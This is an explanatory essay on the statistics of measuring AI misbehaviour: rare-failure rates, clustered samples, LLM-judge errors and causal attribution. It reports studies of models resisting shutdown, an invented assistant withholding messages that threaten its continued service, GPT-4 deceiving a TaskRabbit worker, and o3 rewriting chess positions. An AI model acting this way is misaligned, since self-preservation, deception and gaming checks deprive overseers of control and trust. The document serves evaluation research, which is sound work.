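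The share of users and the share of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania together give a rough idea of how concentrated the signs are. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, more than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT by mid-2025 and sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 25 messages per user per week. If 0.01% of messages show signs, that is 0.0025 messages per user. Dividing by the 0.07% of users who show signs gives 3.6 messages for each of them. If the same number of messages had come from users at random, nearly every one would have come from a different person, and about 0.25% of users would have shown signs. The figures are rounded and come from different months, so the 3.6 could easily be 2 or 5.

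A weekly share of users also cannot be used as a monthly share. If 0.07% of users show signs each week, the monthly share is still 0.07% when they are the same people every week, but about four times as high when they are different people.

An engineering fault at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced an even wider gap. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a routing error that degraded responses by sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on August 5, and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

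The fault also varied by deployment. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which customers can use Claude, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A customer on Vertex AI and a programmer using Claude Code could therefore have honestly given opposite accounts of the same model in the same week. Anthropic reports that it received confusing and contradictory complaints, which made the faults harder to find.

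### Adding up rare failures

If each response fails with probability p, it avoids failing with probability 1 − p. If the responses are independent, all n of them avoid failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the assistant fails in 1 response in 100,000, and a change to its system prompt doubles this to 2 in 100,000.

| Unit | Responses | Chance of a failure before | Chance after | Difference |
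|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 1 | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.001 points |
| One user | 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| An office of 100 users | 100,000 | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| A deployment with 1,000 users | 1,000,000 | 99.995% | over 99.9999% | 0.005 points |

The change doubles the risk to a user but barely affects the chance that the deployment has a failure, which was nearly certain already. The difference is largest for groups that together receive about 69,000 responses, where the chance rises from 50% to 75%. "The effect of the new prompt on the chance of a failure" could refer to any of these rows unless the unit is named.

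Counting failures avoids part of the problem. The expected number of failures is n × p, so it doubles in every row, from 10 to 20 for the deployment. The difference between counting failures and checking whether any occurred matters most when a company judges a repair. Suppose the engineers bring the failure rate back down from 2 to 1 in 100,000. The assistant will almost certainly still fail at least once during the year, so if the company checks only whether it failed again, the repair will look useless, although it prevented about half of the failures.

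When misbehavior is more common, the probability of at least one instance approaches the same ceiling of 100% after far fewer runs. Suppose a manager is due 12 recommendations to discontinue the assistant in a year, and the assistant withholds each with probability 10% under the threat and 5% without it. Her chance of missing at least one is then 72% with the threat and 46% without it. The risk ratio is 2 for a single run and 1.6 for a manager's year.

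Improvements also shrink when they are counted by user instead of by response. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 produced 65% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in difficult conversations about mental health. Suppose such a response had a 10% chance of falling short before the update and 3.5% afterward, and a user in distress received 20 of them. The user's chance of at least one poor response would fall from 88% to 51%, a relative reduction of 42%.

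### Failures that come together

The formula assumes that every response has the same p and that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The next table keeps the average at 10 failures per million responses spread over 1,000 users, and changes only how the failures are distributed.

| Where the failures fall | Users with at least one failure | Chance that the deployment has any failure |
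|---|---|---|
| Evenly, at random | 1.0% | 99.995% |
| Only among the 1% of users who are most at risk | 0.6% | 99.995% |
| In bursts of ten, each with a single user | 0.1% | 63% |

In the second row, each of the ten users at risk has a 63% chance of a failure and everybody else has none, so no user has the average risk of about 0.6%. In the third row, bursts happen once a year on average, so the deployment has a fair chance of having none in a given year. A user who encounters one failure in that row encounters ten.

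Real failures often cluster. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request reached the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. If every request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a programmer would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after about 45 requests. But the rate changed over the month, and sticky routing gave some people long runs of poor responses while others had none.

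A user's messages can also change the risk partway through a conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) compares matched conversations between chatbots and simulated teenagers. When the teenager challenged a limit the chatbot had set, the failure rate rose by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 points for mental health diagnoses and 9.7 points for medication advice. When the teenager declined an offer of outside help, failures involving emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. That last increase was only 1.6 points when a prompt told the chatbots how to treat teenage users. A test made of single questions would miss these increases, because the user never replies to the chatbot's response.

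### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A test before release is usually far smaller than the deployment that follows it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 90.5% chance of completing 10,000 independent trials without a failure. The same model would almost certainly fail at least once in its first million responses. A test with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the test has 520 trials, for example, the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. At that rate, a million responses would include about 5,700 failures.

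Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. They started from the fact that a query can be dangerous even if the model happened to answer it safely once. They defined a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behavior. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once,

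P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The risk of failure can differ between queries. Suppose 999 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and one more has an elicitation probability of 5%. If each query is sent once, the chance of at least one failure is 5.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the last query. A test on 100 of the 1,000 queries, chosen at random, would leave that query out nine times in ten.

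The forecast therefore depends on how dangerous the worst queries become as their number grows. Jones and colleagues estimated it in four steps:

- Measure the elicitation probability of each query in a test set, for example 1,000 queries.
- Take the ten highest and convert each into a score, −log(−log p).
- Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
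- Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as 1 query in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The tests used requests for help making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, the method forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When the method used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one failure in a deployment, the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 20. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 300. A factor of 20 is still a large error for a company deciding whether to release a product, but it is much better than assuming there is no risk because testing found no failures.

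In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, so each case resembled one company's customized assistant. They generated 100,000 system prompts and gave the model questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding being taken offline. They forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice under any of the prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points over all questions, and by 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned choice more likely than the other. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

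The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source. Real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and attackers adapt deliberately, so the worst query in next year's traffic may be of a kind that no test set contained.

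### Counting independent samples

Clustering also affects how much a set of test results can prove. Suppose the engineers write 200 scenarios and sample the assistant 50 times in each, for 10,000 samples. In some scenarios it withholds the recommendation often and in others hardly ever, so 50 samples from one scenario tell them less than 50 samples from different scenarios. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the samples in a scenario are. It is the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. With m samples per scenario, the *design effect* is

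1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The formula gives the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 10,000 samples are equivalent to 10,000 / 15.7 ≈ 640 independent ones. The correct confidence interval is almost four times as wide as the one the engineers would get if they ignored the clustering by scenario.

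A correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, measured 0.258 with 20 samples per prompt. Its 2,400 answers therefore carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026) calls the mistake of treating repeated answers as independent *pseudoreplication*, a term from ecology.

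Taking more samples from the same scenarios soon stops helping. With 200 scenarios and a correlation of 0.3, an unlimited number of samples would be equivalent to only 667 independent ones. If the engineers instead wrote 1,000 scenarios and took 10 samples from each, the total would still be 10,000 samples, but they would be equivalent to about 2,700 independent ones. The usual corrections for clustering also understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 clusters (here, scenarios), according to *GYROval*.

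The correction applies if the 200 scenarios are a sample of the situations the assistant will meet and the engineers want to estimate its average rate of withholding over all of them. If they care only about these 200, differences between scenarios add no uncertainty, because the data include all of them.

Comparisons need different treatment. If the engineers run every scenario both with and without the threat, the runs are paired, like training runs that share a starting model, and most of the difference between scenarios cancels out. *Who Gets Named* compared models on the same prompts, so its comparisons were paired too. Applying the design effect to them would have made the intervals wider when they should have been narrower. Even with pairing, the engineers would have to allow for the threat's effect varying between scenarios.

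Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make these corrections. Kaur discusses the report that Anthropic published with Claude 2, in which the model gave a harmful response in 4 cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt counted as a case when at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses. The rate was therefore 1.2% of prompts and between 0.2% and 1.2% of responses. The rate per response matters more to users, since responses are what they receive, but readers can't calculate it exactly from the report.

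Kaur also considers experts who attack a model by adapting each attempt to the model's previous reply. An expert who makes a hundred such attempts has run one trial, because the later attempts depend on the earlier ones. A second trial would have to start from the beginning, with another expert or at least without anything learned from the first.

### What the researchers randomized

Suppose the company wants to know whether a warm style makes managers rely too much on the assistant. It could choose the style of each reply at random and measure how a warm reply affects a manager's next message. But because every manager would receive about as many warm replies as plain ones, the experiment could not show how six months of only warm replies would affect her, however many replies it included.

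If the style is assigned separately for each reply, even the effect on the next message is hard to interpret, because earlier replies stay in the conversation. A warm reply on one turn can change what the assistant and the manager write on the next, when the assigned style may be plain. This is interference between units, which also occurs when AI agents in an experiment influence one another. Assigning one style to each conversation removes the interference within conversations, and assigning one to each manager also removes interference between that manager's conversations. If managers in an office share advice on using the assistant, the company may have to assign one style to each office. Assigning styles to larger units reduces interference but leaves fewer units to compare.

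In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions. Each condition combined one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants were asked to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, but the trial had 981 units because each person had one condition and one loneliness score at the end.

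The random assignment supports only some of the conclusions that people might draw from the trial:

| Claim | What the trial can show |
|---|---|
| A voice chatbot leaves people less lonely than a text chatbot | The researchers assigned the version at random, so they can compare the groups |
| Using a chatbot for longer each day makes people lonelier | Participants chose how long to chat, so the link may have other causes |
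| Using a chatbot makes people less lonely than not using one | Nothing, because every participant used one |

Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks in all conditions. Fang and colleagues point out that the season or the holidays could explain this. Participants who chatted longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study than those who chatted less, even after adjustment for their initial loneliness. Chatting longer may have made them lonelier, or people who became lonelier during the month may have turned to the chatbot more.

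On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the voice groups scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than the text group, about a twentieth of the standard deviation among participants. But the analysis adjusted for daily use, which itself depended on the chatbot version. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with the text chatbot and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Among people who chatted for the same time, those who had text may have been keener on chatting than those who had the voice, so the adjusted groups may differ in ways that randomization would have evened out. A comparison without this adjustment would estimate the whole effect of giving somebody a voice chatbot, including any effect of the extra minutes.

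In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a month of use differs from one session. They steered a Llama model to be more or less "relationship-seeking", which meant expressing emotions, talking about itself and showing interest in the user as a friend might. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to on weekdays for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

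In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions steered the other way. By the twentieth session, this advantage had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment had grown. Participants reported more sadness each week at the end of their conversations, and the increase was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

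A company that compared the versions by ratings of single conversations would have chosen a relationship-seeking one, just as OpenAI's early tests favored the sycophantic GPT-4o. The ratings would have been accurate for the first day, but Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those developers use in training overestimate how much people will like such behavior in the long run. Their trial ended after a month, so it cannot show whether the attachment fades or deepens over a year.

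## What counts as the misbehavior, and who decides?

For each run, the engineers have so far recorded only whether the assistant withheld the recommendation. Other people in the company may care more about whether it broke its instructions, protected itself or harmed the manager. The threat can affect each of these outcomes differently, as in these invented figures.

| Outcome | How the engineers could measure it | With the threat | Without it | Effect |
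|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message did not reach the manager | Compare the inbox with what she received | 10% | 5% | +5 points |
| The assistant acted against its instructions | Read each run alongside the instructions | 6% | 4% | +2 points |
| The assistant protected itself | Compare its handling of messages about itself and about other things | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The manager was harmed | Ask her later what she missed and what it cost her | 2% | 1% | +1 point |

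A short program can measure the first outcome. A reader has to judge the second, because an instruction to pass on "whatever needs her attention" can be interpreted in different ways. In these figures, the instructions arguably allowed 4 of every 10 omissions under the threat. Harm depends on events after the run, since the manager may lose nothing if the colleague repeats his recommendation to her over lunch.

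Counting broken instructions can mislead when the treatment is an instruction. Suppose the engineers add the sentence telling the assistant to consult the manager when it is unsure, and the assistant ignores it. Leaving out a doubtful message without asking now breaks the instructions, so the violation rate rises even though the assistant does what it did before. The engineers need a definition of misbehavior that stays the same in both conditions.

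Järviniemi and colleagues used definitions of this kind in an experiment that included a very similar assistant. They gave their LLM judges (language models that label other models' outputs) a description of a specific act, such as suppressing a certain message, rather than a general account of bad behavior. They then ran samples and reworded the judges' instructions until the judges rarely disagreed with the researchers. This shows that the judges applied the researchers' definition correctly, but other people might have chosen a different definition. For example, a manager who wants to see everything and a company that wants short summaries would disagree about which omissions are misbehavior.

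A narrow definition can also leave out behavior that has the same effect. An assistant that lists the recommendation last among forty items has not suppressed it if only withholding counts. If a new prompt made the assistant bury messages instead of withholding them, the recorded rate would fall, but the manager would miss just as much.

### A motive inside the outcome

"The assistant protected itself" means that it withheld the message because doing so would help keep it in service. This outcome contains a causal claim that needs its own comparison, which the engineers could make by changing what the colleague wants to discontinue. Suppose the assistant withholds 10% of recommendations to discontinue it and 9% of equally blunt recommendations to cancel a printer contract. The subject of the message then makes a difference of only 1 percentage point, whereas labeling every withheld message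 as self-protection would have given a rate of 10%.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe a similar problem in comparing models. Suppose a newly trained model interferes with shutdown procedures less often than older models do. Its training may have weakened a tendency toward self-preservation, or it may have made the model less likely to tamper with anything people have set up. Either explanation fits the lower rate of interference, but they predict different behavior when a threat to the model does not look like a shutdown procedure.

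This is why they write "unsanctioned" behavior and avoid "misaligned". They think "misaligned" suggests that the model acted as it did because its values differ from those of humans. They consider this a prominent explanation, but their observations often allow others. They also say that much of what they saw was fairly benign compared with the blackmail in some well-known demonstrations. Calling behavior "unsanctioned" still requires a judgment about what people would permit, but not a theory of why the model acted.

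### Identical answers, different rates

Even with an agreed definition, the scoring can change the result. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers from the two models they had fine-tuned on harmless but unusual data. A judge scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and a low score, with the cutoff at 30, counted as misaligned. They varied the judge, how they read its score, and whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned.

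| Judge and scoring rule | Model trained on unpopular tastes | Model trained on answers that mention feces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, likeliest score, cutoff excluded | 3.72% | 3.15% | 0.57 points |
| GPT-4o mini, likeliest score, cutoff included | 9.62% | 6.78% | 2.84 points |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88% | 4.52% | 1.36 points |
| GPT-5 mini, single score, cutoff excluded | 8.02% | 5.18% | 2.84 points |
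| GPT-5 mini, single score, cutoff included | 12.87% | 7.18% | 5.69 points |

The first model's rate ranges from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same answers. The cutoff matters so much because many scores fall exactly on it. For another model, trained on legal material, counting those scores raised the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%. The weighted average avoids this problem because it weights each possible score by the probability the judge gives it, so few averages land exactly on the cutoff of 30. For example, if the judge gives a probability of 60% to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 20, the average is 26.

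Gupta and colleagues recommend treating such rates as relative measures rather than guarantees of safety. Their own figures show that relative measures are safer to use but still not very stable. The first model scores worse than the second under all five rules, but the gap is ten times as large under one rule as under another. A researcher who tried all five rules and reported the largest gap could make a small effect look substantial.

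A judge can also apply a faulty definition consistently. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios whose creators reported 97.1% agreement with humans. In 27 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model needed. In one of these, a client has a certificate for a $50,000 donation and asks a junior associate, played by the model, to show it to the tax authority. The prompt omits the fact that the client never made the donation, but the judge receives this information and treats refusal as the correct response. A model could therefore appear deceptive for presenting a certificate it had no clear reason to doubt.

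### When a judge's errors create an effect

*Sensitivity* is the proportion of true cases of misbehavior that a judge flags, and *specificity* is the proportion of harmless cases that it clears. If the true rate is θ, the sensitivity q₁ and the specificity q₀, then

judged rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the misbehavior that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. If q₁ and q₀ are the same with and without the treatment, subtracting one judged rate from the other gives

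judged effect = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true effect

If a judge does better than guessing, the multiplier is between 0 and 1. The judge's errors then shrink the effect but do not reverse it, and they leave an effect of zero unchanged.

The treatment can also affect the judge's errors. Suppose the outcome is whether the assistant's summary misleads the manager about her inbox, and the threat makes the summary longer and more defensive. The judge might mistake defensiveness for dishonesty, or miss real omissions because the summary is long and polished.

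| Judge's errors | True rates, with and without the threat | Judged rates | True effect | Judged effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of cases and has 2% false alarms in both conditions | 10% and 5% | 10.8% and 6.4% | 5 points | 4.4 points |
| The same, except 7% false alarms with the threat | 5% and 5% | 11.2% and 6.4% | 0 points | 4.8 points |
| The same as the first row, except that it catches only 50% of cases with the threat | 10% and 5% | 6.8% and 6.4% | 5 points | 0.4 points |

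In the second row, the judge creates nearly all of the effect the engineers were looking for. In the third, it hides a real effect. Running more cases would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the judge reverses the sign of the effect. A new version of a system raises the true pass rate by 2 percentage points, to 65%, but the judge is 3 points less sensitive to the new version's successes, so the judged pass rate falls by 0.25 points.

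A judge with high overall accuracy can still distort a comparison if its errors differ between the groups being compared. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) traces this problem to epidemiology, where a medical test that works better in one group than in another distorts comparisons between them. It recommends validating a judge for one specified comparison, including the outcome, the two prompts and the population, instead of declaring the judge valid in general. The comparison can be wrong even when the errors cancel out on average. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which language models stand in for survey respondents. If the errors average +δ/2 in one group and −δ/2 in the other, the overall mean error is zero, but the estimated difference is wrong by δ.

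Researchers can correct for known errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a set of answers that people have also labeled. Rearranging the first formula then gives

true rate = (judged rate − (1 − q₀)) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For the first row of the table, this gives (0.108 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.10, the correct 10%. The second row needs separate error rates for the two conditions, so people have to label some summaries from each, preferably without knowing which condition a summary came from. If they checked 200 harmless summaries per condition, they would expect about 14 false alarms with the threat and 4 without it.

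Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, built a method around such checks because judges often reward longer and more elaborate answers regardless of quality. They learned how to convert a judge's scores into trusted labels for one system, then tested whether the conversion still worked for other systems. It worked for three but overrated one they had designed to be unhelpful. But their trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the test measures agreement with a stronger model rather than with people.

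### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave 13 models a list of math problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

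Researchers agree that these models kept answering problems but disagree about whether they did so to preserve themselves. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated this in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using a similar setup and running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each version.

| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance; the shutdown warning appears during the task | 7% |
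| In advance, that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown comes before everything else, and how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and that the model itself will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Google DeepMind concludes that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions. The user had asked the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, without making clear which mattered more. In runs where Gemini did not comply after the advance warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these runs, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini always complied.

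The 93% of runs in which Gemini did not comply at first and the 88% to 95% for Palisade's models measure different outcomes. Palisade counted successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately fetching the next problem, including looking at files or submitting answers early. Gemini sometimes made no call because, in its reasoning, doing nothing was the way to accept the shutdown. Those runs count as noncompliance under Google DeepMind's strict definition, even though they are almost the opposite of resistance.

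The last version in the table is the strongest evidence against a survival drive, because a model that valued its survival would have had as much reason to resist shutdown after finishing the task as before. The results with clarified instructions are harder to interpret, because those instructions changed both the priority of the shutdown and the explanation of how to comply. A firm order could also override a weak preference for survival, and Google DeepMind accepts that such a preference may exist. 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

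A member of the Palisade team has since agreed that something like a drive to complete the task explains much of the behavior, and says the team never attributed it to a general wish to survive. He notes that the priority instruction did not eliminate resistance in every model. He also thinks readers should ask how hard researchers searched for a prompt that produced the behavior, and says that in this case it appeared on about the second attempt.

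The remaining disagreement is partly about what "self-preservation" means. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one critic argues that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is following exactly the reasoning that worries safety researchers, since shutdown would obstruct almost any task. Nanda's side distinguishes this from a preference that the model carries from one task to another. If resistance to shutdown comes only from the task at hand, a clear rule in the prompt should prevent it, but a lasting preference might survive such a rule. Another commenter suggests giving a model its goal through fine-tuning instead of instructions, to test whether it still resists when the user hasn't given it two conflicting orders.

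Thorstad considers the evidence too weak to support fears of catastrophe. Palisade studied one task where no significant harm was possible, and most of the trouble after the models were told to allow shutdown came from Grok 4. This is a fair objection to forecasts about future systems. It matters less to someone who has to turn a machine off today, because a misunderstanding can keep the machine running just as a survival drive would. Google DeepMind calls this accident risk and considers it a legitimate concern.

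### Three levels of claim

Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers state which of three kinds of claim they are making.

- A behavioral claim describes what a model does: in a given setting, and according to a given way of scoring, a behavior occurs at a certain rate. It requires a measurable definition and a reliable measurement.
- A functional claim describes what the behavior leads to. The effect has to appear consistently across reasonable changes in users, wording and setting, in a context where people might really use the model. If the claim is that people come to harm, the evidence normally has to include people, not only an LLM judge.
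- A causal-mechanistic claim explains why the behavior happens. It requires interventions and tests of other explanations. The cause may be a feature of the prompt, a training signal or something inside the model.

The claim that the assistant withholds 10% of recommendations is behavioral. The claim that managers suffer as a result is functional. Withholding was the outcome in the engineers' experiment, but in this claim it is the treatment, passing the message on is the comparator, and harm is the outcome. The engineers' randomized experiment supports a narrow causal-mechanistic claim, that the threat in the prompt raises the rate of withholding. It does not support the claim that the assistant withholds messages to protect itself, because the engineers did not test that explanation against others.

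Researchers do not have to establish the levels in order. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment on refusals as good causal-mechanistic evidence, although it did not first show harm. The experimenters found a direction in several models' activations that seemed to control whether the models refused harmful requests. When they removed it, the refusals disappeared and the models' general abilities stayed nearly the same. The level of evidence needed also depends on the decision. Behavioral evidence can justify monitoring a model, but the case for restricting its use is stronger if someone has shown that the behavior causes harm.

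### Anecdotes and mental language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, where Järviniemi also works, argue that the claims in much of the research on misbehavior go beyond the evidence. They compare studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words. But researchers had picked out impressive moments without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

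One of their modern examples is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the site for the model. The prompts are not public, so nobody can tell how much the outcome depended on the researcher's help.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing control conditions. A study of models playing chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to hack the game, although they might have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the finding for o3, which tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of games. Similarly, they argue that a model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better may waver between them. They consider this formally equivalent to many reported cases of scheming, including models that waver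 between finishing a task and shutting down. The comparison is a good reason to doubt claims about motive, but wavering over a shutdown can still do damage.

Their last complaint is about words such as "pretends", "knows" and "willing". They argue that deception requires a model to keep an accurate representation of the facts while giving somebody else a false one, so a false statement alone does not establish it. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about the actor's own wishes. They do not ask researchers to abandon such terms altogether, and they accept that anecdotes can reveal risks worth studying. They also concede that early, less rigorous reports are sometimes justified because models are improving so quickly.

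Gupta and colleagues give the case for keeping human terms. Words like "deception" let researchers explain a risk quickly to policymakers and help them decide what to look for before anyone has an exact definition. Some traits, such as pursuing goals, may arise in both animals and machines, in which case calling them "anthropomorphic" assumes that they belong to humans. Another argument is caution, since calls for more evidence delayed tobacco regulation long after tobacco's harms were apparent. Gupta and colleagues accept that people may have to act on weak evidence, but they object to describing it as strong.

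They would keep the terms and define them for each study. The engineers could define "self-protective withholding" as how much more often the assistant withholds recommendations that it be discontinued than equally blunt recommendations about other products. Compared with the printer contract, the difference was 1 percentage point.

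## What would have happened in that one conversation?

The engineers' experiment shows the threat's average effect, but the manager who missed a message wants to know its effect that morning. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) calls the first kind of question *effects of causes* and the second *causes of effects*. Courts often have to answer the second kind because they assign responsibility for past events.

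Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, list four questions that somebody can ask about a single case. Their example is a woman who took a drug and developed diabetes. The same questions apply to the message-sorting assistant:

| Question | In the example | Answer from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | The instructions contain the threat. Will the assistant withhold the next recommendation? | 10% chance |
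| Backcasting | The assistant withheld a recommendation. Did its instructions contain the threat? | 67% chance, if half of all runs have the threat |
| Decision | Should the company delete the threat? | Deleting it saves 5 recommendations in 100 |
| Attribution | The threat was there and the assistant withheld the message. Did it do so because of the threat? | None yet |

Of the 150 runs in which the assistant withheld the message, 100 had the threat, which gives the 67%. This is not the probability that the threat was to blame, because the assistant might have withheld some of those 100 messages anyway. In the attribution question, we know that the threat was present and that the message was withheld, but not whether the threat caused the withholding.

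### The probability of necessity

Courts often apply a "but for" test, asking whether the harm would have occurred but for what the defendant did. The *probability of necessity* (PN) puts a number on the answer. It is the probability that the assistant would have passed the message on without the threat, given that the threat was present and the assistant withheld the message:

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | threat, Y(1) = 1)

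Other writers call the same quantity the probability of causation, as *A Matching Based Theoretical Framework for Estimating Probability of Causation* (2018) points out.

The experiment limits what this probability can be. The assistant withholds half as many messages without the threat, so at most half of those withheld with it would have gone missing anyway, and possibly none. PN is therefore between 0.5 and 1. In general, when the threat is assigned at random,

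max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(passed on | no threat) / P(withheld | threat))

RR is the risk ratio, here 2, so the lower bound is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The upper bound is 1, because 0.95 / 0.10 is more than 1. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) stresses that a range like this remains even with the best possible data on the effects of causes. With limited data, the ends of the range are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the engineers' risk ratio runs from about 1.4 to 2.8, which would put the lower bound between 0.31 and 0.64.

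Knowing more about the case can narrow the range. Suppose half the recommendations are blunt and half are polite, and the threat affects the two kinds differently.

| Recommendation | Withheld with the threat | Withheld without it | PN is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 18% | 2% | 0.89 |
| Polite | 2% | 8% | 0 |
| All | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |

The threat very probably made the difference if the missing message was blunt, but the experiment gives no lower bound above zero if it was polite. Even if nobody kept a copy of the message, the engineers can get a lower bound higher than 0.5. Of the recommendations withheld under the threat, 90% are blunt, so the lower bound is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.80. Dawid and Musio show that this kind of information raises the overall lower bound only if the treatment increases the risk in some groups and reduces it in others.

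These calculations assume that the threat was present for reasons unrelated to the run. If managers write their own instructions, the engineers need both an experiment and the records of ordinary use. Jin Tian and Pearl published bounds for this situation in 2000. Their lower bound is

PN ≥ [P(withheld) − P(withheld if the engineers remove every threat)] / P(threat and withheld)

Suppose 20% of runs in ordinary use include a threat. The assistant withholds the recommendation in 20% of those runs and in 4% of the others, or 7.2% overall. When the engineers remove every threat, the rate falls to 5%. The lower bound is (0.072 − 0.05) / 0.04 = 0.55. They would have calculated 1 − 4/20 = 0.80 from the records alone, which is too high because managers who write threats also receive blunter mail.

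### The draw behind the output

The engineers can remove some of the uncertainty by using that morning's batch of messages instead of an average over many batches. Suppose they rerun that batch 1,000 times with the threat and 1,000 times without it, using a new sampling seed each time, and again find that the assistant withholds the message in 10% and 5% of runs, respectively. The output is randomly sampled even when the weights and prompt are fixed, and these rates imply that withholding the message that morning was neither inevitable nor extremely unlikely.

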